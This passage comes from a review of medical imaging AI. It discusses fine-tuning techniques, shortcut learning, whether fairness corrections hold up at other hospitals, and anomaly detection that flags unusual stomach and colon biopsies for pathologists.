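The correction is proportional to the prediction error, p − y, and changes the encoder only along the direction of the training input x. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for familiar inputs but not for very different ones, and one output layer may no longer suit both. If developers train the output layer first, the error is already smaller when they start to adjust the encoder, so the encoder changes less. In tests outside medicine, this two-step method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

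The method could preserve a distinction between two rare lung diseases that the encoder learned in pretraining, even if the new labels include neither disease. It doesn't remove shortcuts, because an output layer trained on confounded data can immediately start using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. Preserving features doesn't always help either, as BioViL-T's results on children's X-rays showed.

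Another option is to average the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

In the simple weighted model, setting α to 0.5 halves what fine-tuning added to the shortcut's weight, but also what it added to the weight of a real sign. Averaging may therefore restore an ability that fine-tuning damaged, such as MedVLM-R1's ability to read X-rays. GRPO's penalty is similar in that it is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Averaging can't supply knowledge of a rare disease that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models lack. The pretrained model must also already be able to give diagnoses, so the method suits vision-language models better than an encoder with no output layer.

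The choice of pretrained model also affects how readily the fine-tuned model learns shortcuts. *From Cats to CTs* (Juodelyte, 2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with networks pretrained on medical images, after fine-tuning both on medical images with controlled confounders. Both classified images about equally well, but the ImageNet networks were substantially more prone to shortcuts. Ordinary test scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

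### Whether corrections last at another hospital

The largest test of these corrections had discouraging results. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the RareSeek-R1 team) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict pneumothorax, pleural effusion, an enlarged heart or no finding. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including rebalancing, group DRO and adversarial training, that corrected for age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

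One study measured fairness by the gap between patient groups in how often a network missed disease. After ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on MIMIC-CXR while keeping a similar AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other institutions. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the outside images. The relationship was positive but weak in three more combinations and stronger in the other eight, and for pleural effusion and age it was almost perfect (R = 0.98). Corrections can therefore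 carry over to another hospital, but a good result at the first hospital doesn't guarantee it.

A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at the next, because equalising error rates at the first can't control how much each group's images will differ at the second. In an example from the study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a network trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

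The preprint also compares ways of choosing a network when developers have data only from their own hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, networks whose features revealed the least about the attribute were fairer on average than networks with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Of the training methods, adversarial training had the smallest average gap on outside data. (The p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are too small for a comparison of 42 settings and probably treat resampled results as independent.)

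This seems to conflict with the benchmark by Müller and Berens, where adversarial training did much worse than rebalancing. But they measured AUROC after creating a very strong link with sex and reversing it, while Yang's team measured fairness at hospitals with naturally occurring links. A method can make error rates more equal without giving the best diagnoses.

The corrections also had drawbacks. For the "no finding" label, fairer networks had lower F1 scores, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups. Yang and colleagues tested only four common labels, so the effect on rare diseases is unknown. Removing information about age could be especially harmful if a rare disease occurs mainly in children, because age would then be real evidence of the disease.

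### Passing unfamiliar cases to a doctor

Software can also help without diagnosing a rare disease, by recognising that a case looks unusual and sending it to a doctor. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) tested this on stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. Ten common findings account for about 90% of such cases, and the other 10% in their data covered 56 diseases.

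Their best method trained a network to distinguish small patches of tissue with common findings from patches of other tissue, such as kidney, liver and prostate. The training data included none of the infrequent findings. In testing, the network estimated the probability that each patch did not belong with the common findings. The slide's anomaly score was the average probability for the highest-scoring 10% of its patches.

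The confidence of an ordinary classifier is a poor substitute for this score. Dippel and colleagues cite a classifier for two types of lung cancer that was designed to estimate its own uncertainty. It still confidently assigned 21.5% of slides showing other cancers to one of the two types.

The anomaly detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. It gave high scores to cancers that looked very different, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from elsewhere. For several diagnoses, the researchers had only one slide. Without retraining, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon on slides from a Munich hospital with a different type of scanner.

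The Munich test was somewhat easier than routine use would be, because the researchers excluded slides with obvious tearing specific to that laboratory. In the original hospital's data, 74 of the 200 slides with infrequent findings came from archives going back to 2000, while those with common findings dated from 2020 and 2021, so signs of ageing could have raised some anomaly scores. Ageing is unlikely to be the main reason for the stomach result, because the Munich slides all dated from 2020 to 2023 and the score there was almost the same.

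The detector scored patches with damaged or blurred areas lower than diseased patches but higher than most normal ones (AUROC 0.76 for the stomach and 0.81 for the colon). Such irrelevant cues would usually cause unnecessary reviews, which are less dangerous than missed cancers.

The detector missed pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the colon, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection visible as a thin fuzzy line on the tissue surface. It also gave lower scores to two subtle forms of bowel inflammation, collagenous and lymphocytic colitis. Pathologists usually need special stains to identify the infection and both forms of inflammation.

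A hospital could use the detector to decide which cases need close attention. The table shows the share of cases the detector could clear as having no infrequent finding, depending on how many infrequent findings it had to catch. The last column excludes pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis.

| Infrequent findings caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, two conditions left out |
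|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

In *AI in medicine*, a statement from LMU Munich, Klauschen, one of the researchers, says that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. For colon cases, a hospital could get close to that share only by accepting some missed findings or leaving out the two difficult conditions.

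A detector that caught 100% of these findings can still miss new ones. For the stomach, the threshold depends on the lowest score among 100 slides with infrequent findings. A new such slide has about a one in 101 chance of scoring lower, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3%. In 10,000 stomach biopsies, 1,000 of them with infrequent findings, the detector would clear about 3,260 of the common cases and miss about ten of the infrequent ones.

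Many of the infrequent findings are not rare diseases. Bowel cancer and Crohn's disease, for example, are uncommon among these biopsies but not in the population. A rare disease that closely resembles a common finding might get a low score and never reach a doctor. When the detector does flag a rare disease, a pathologist still has to identify it, perhaps with a model fine-tuned on rare cases or a search for similar cases.
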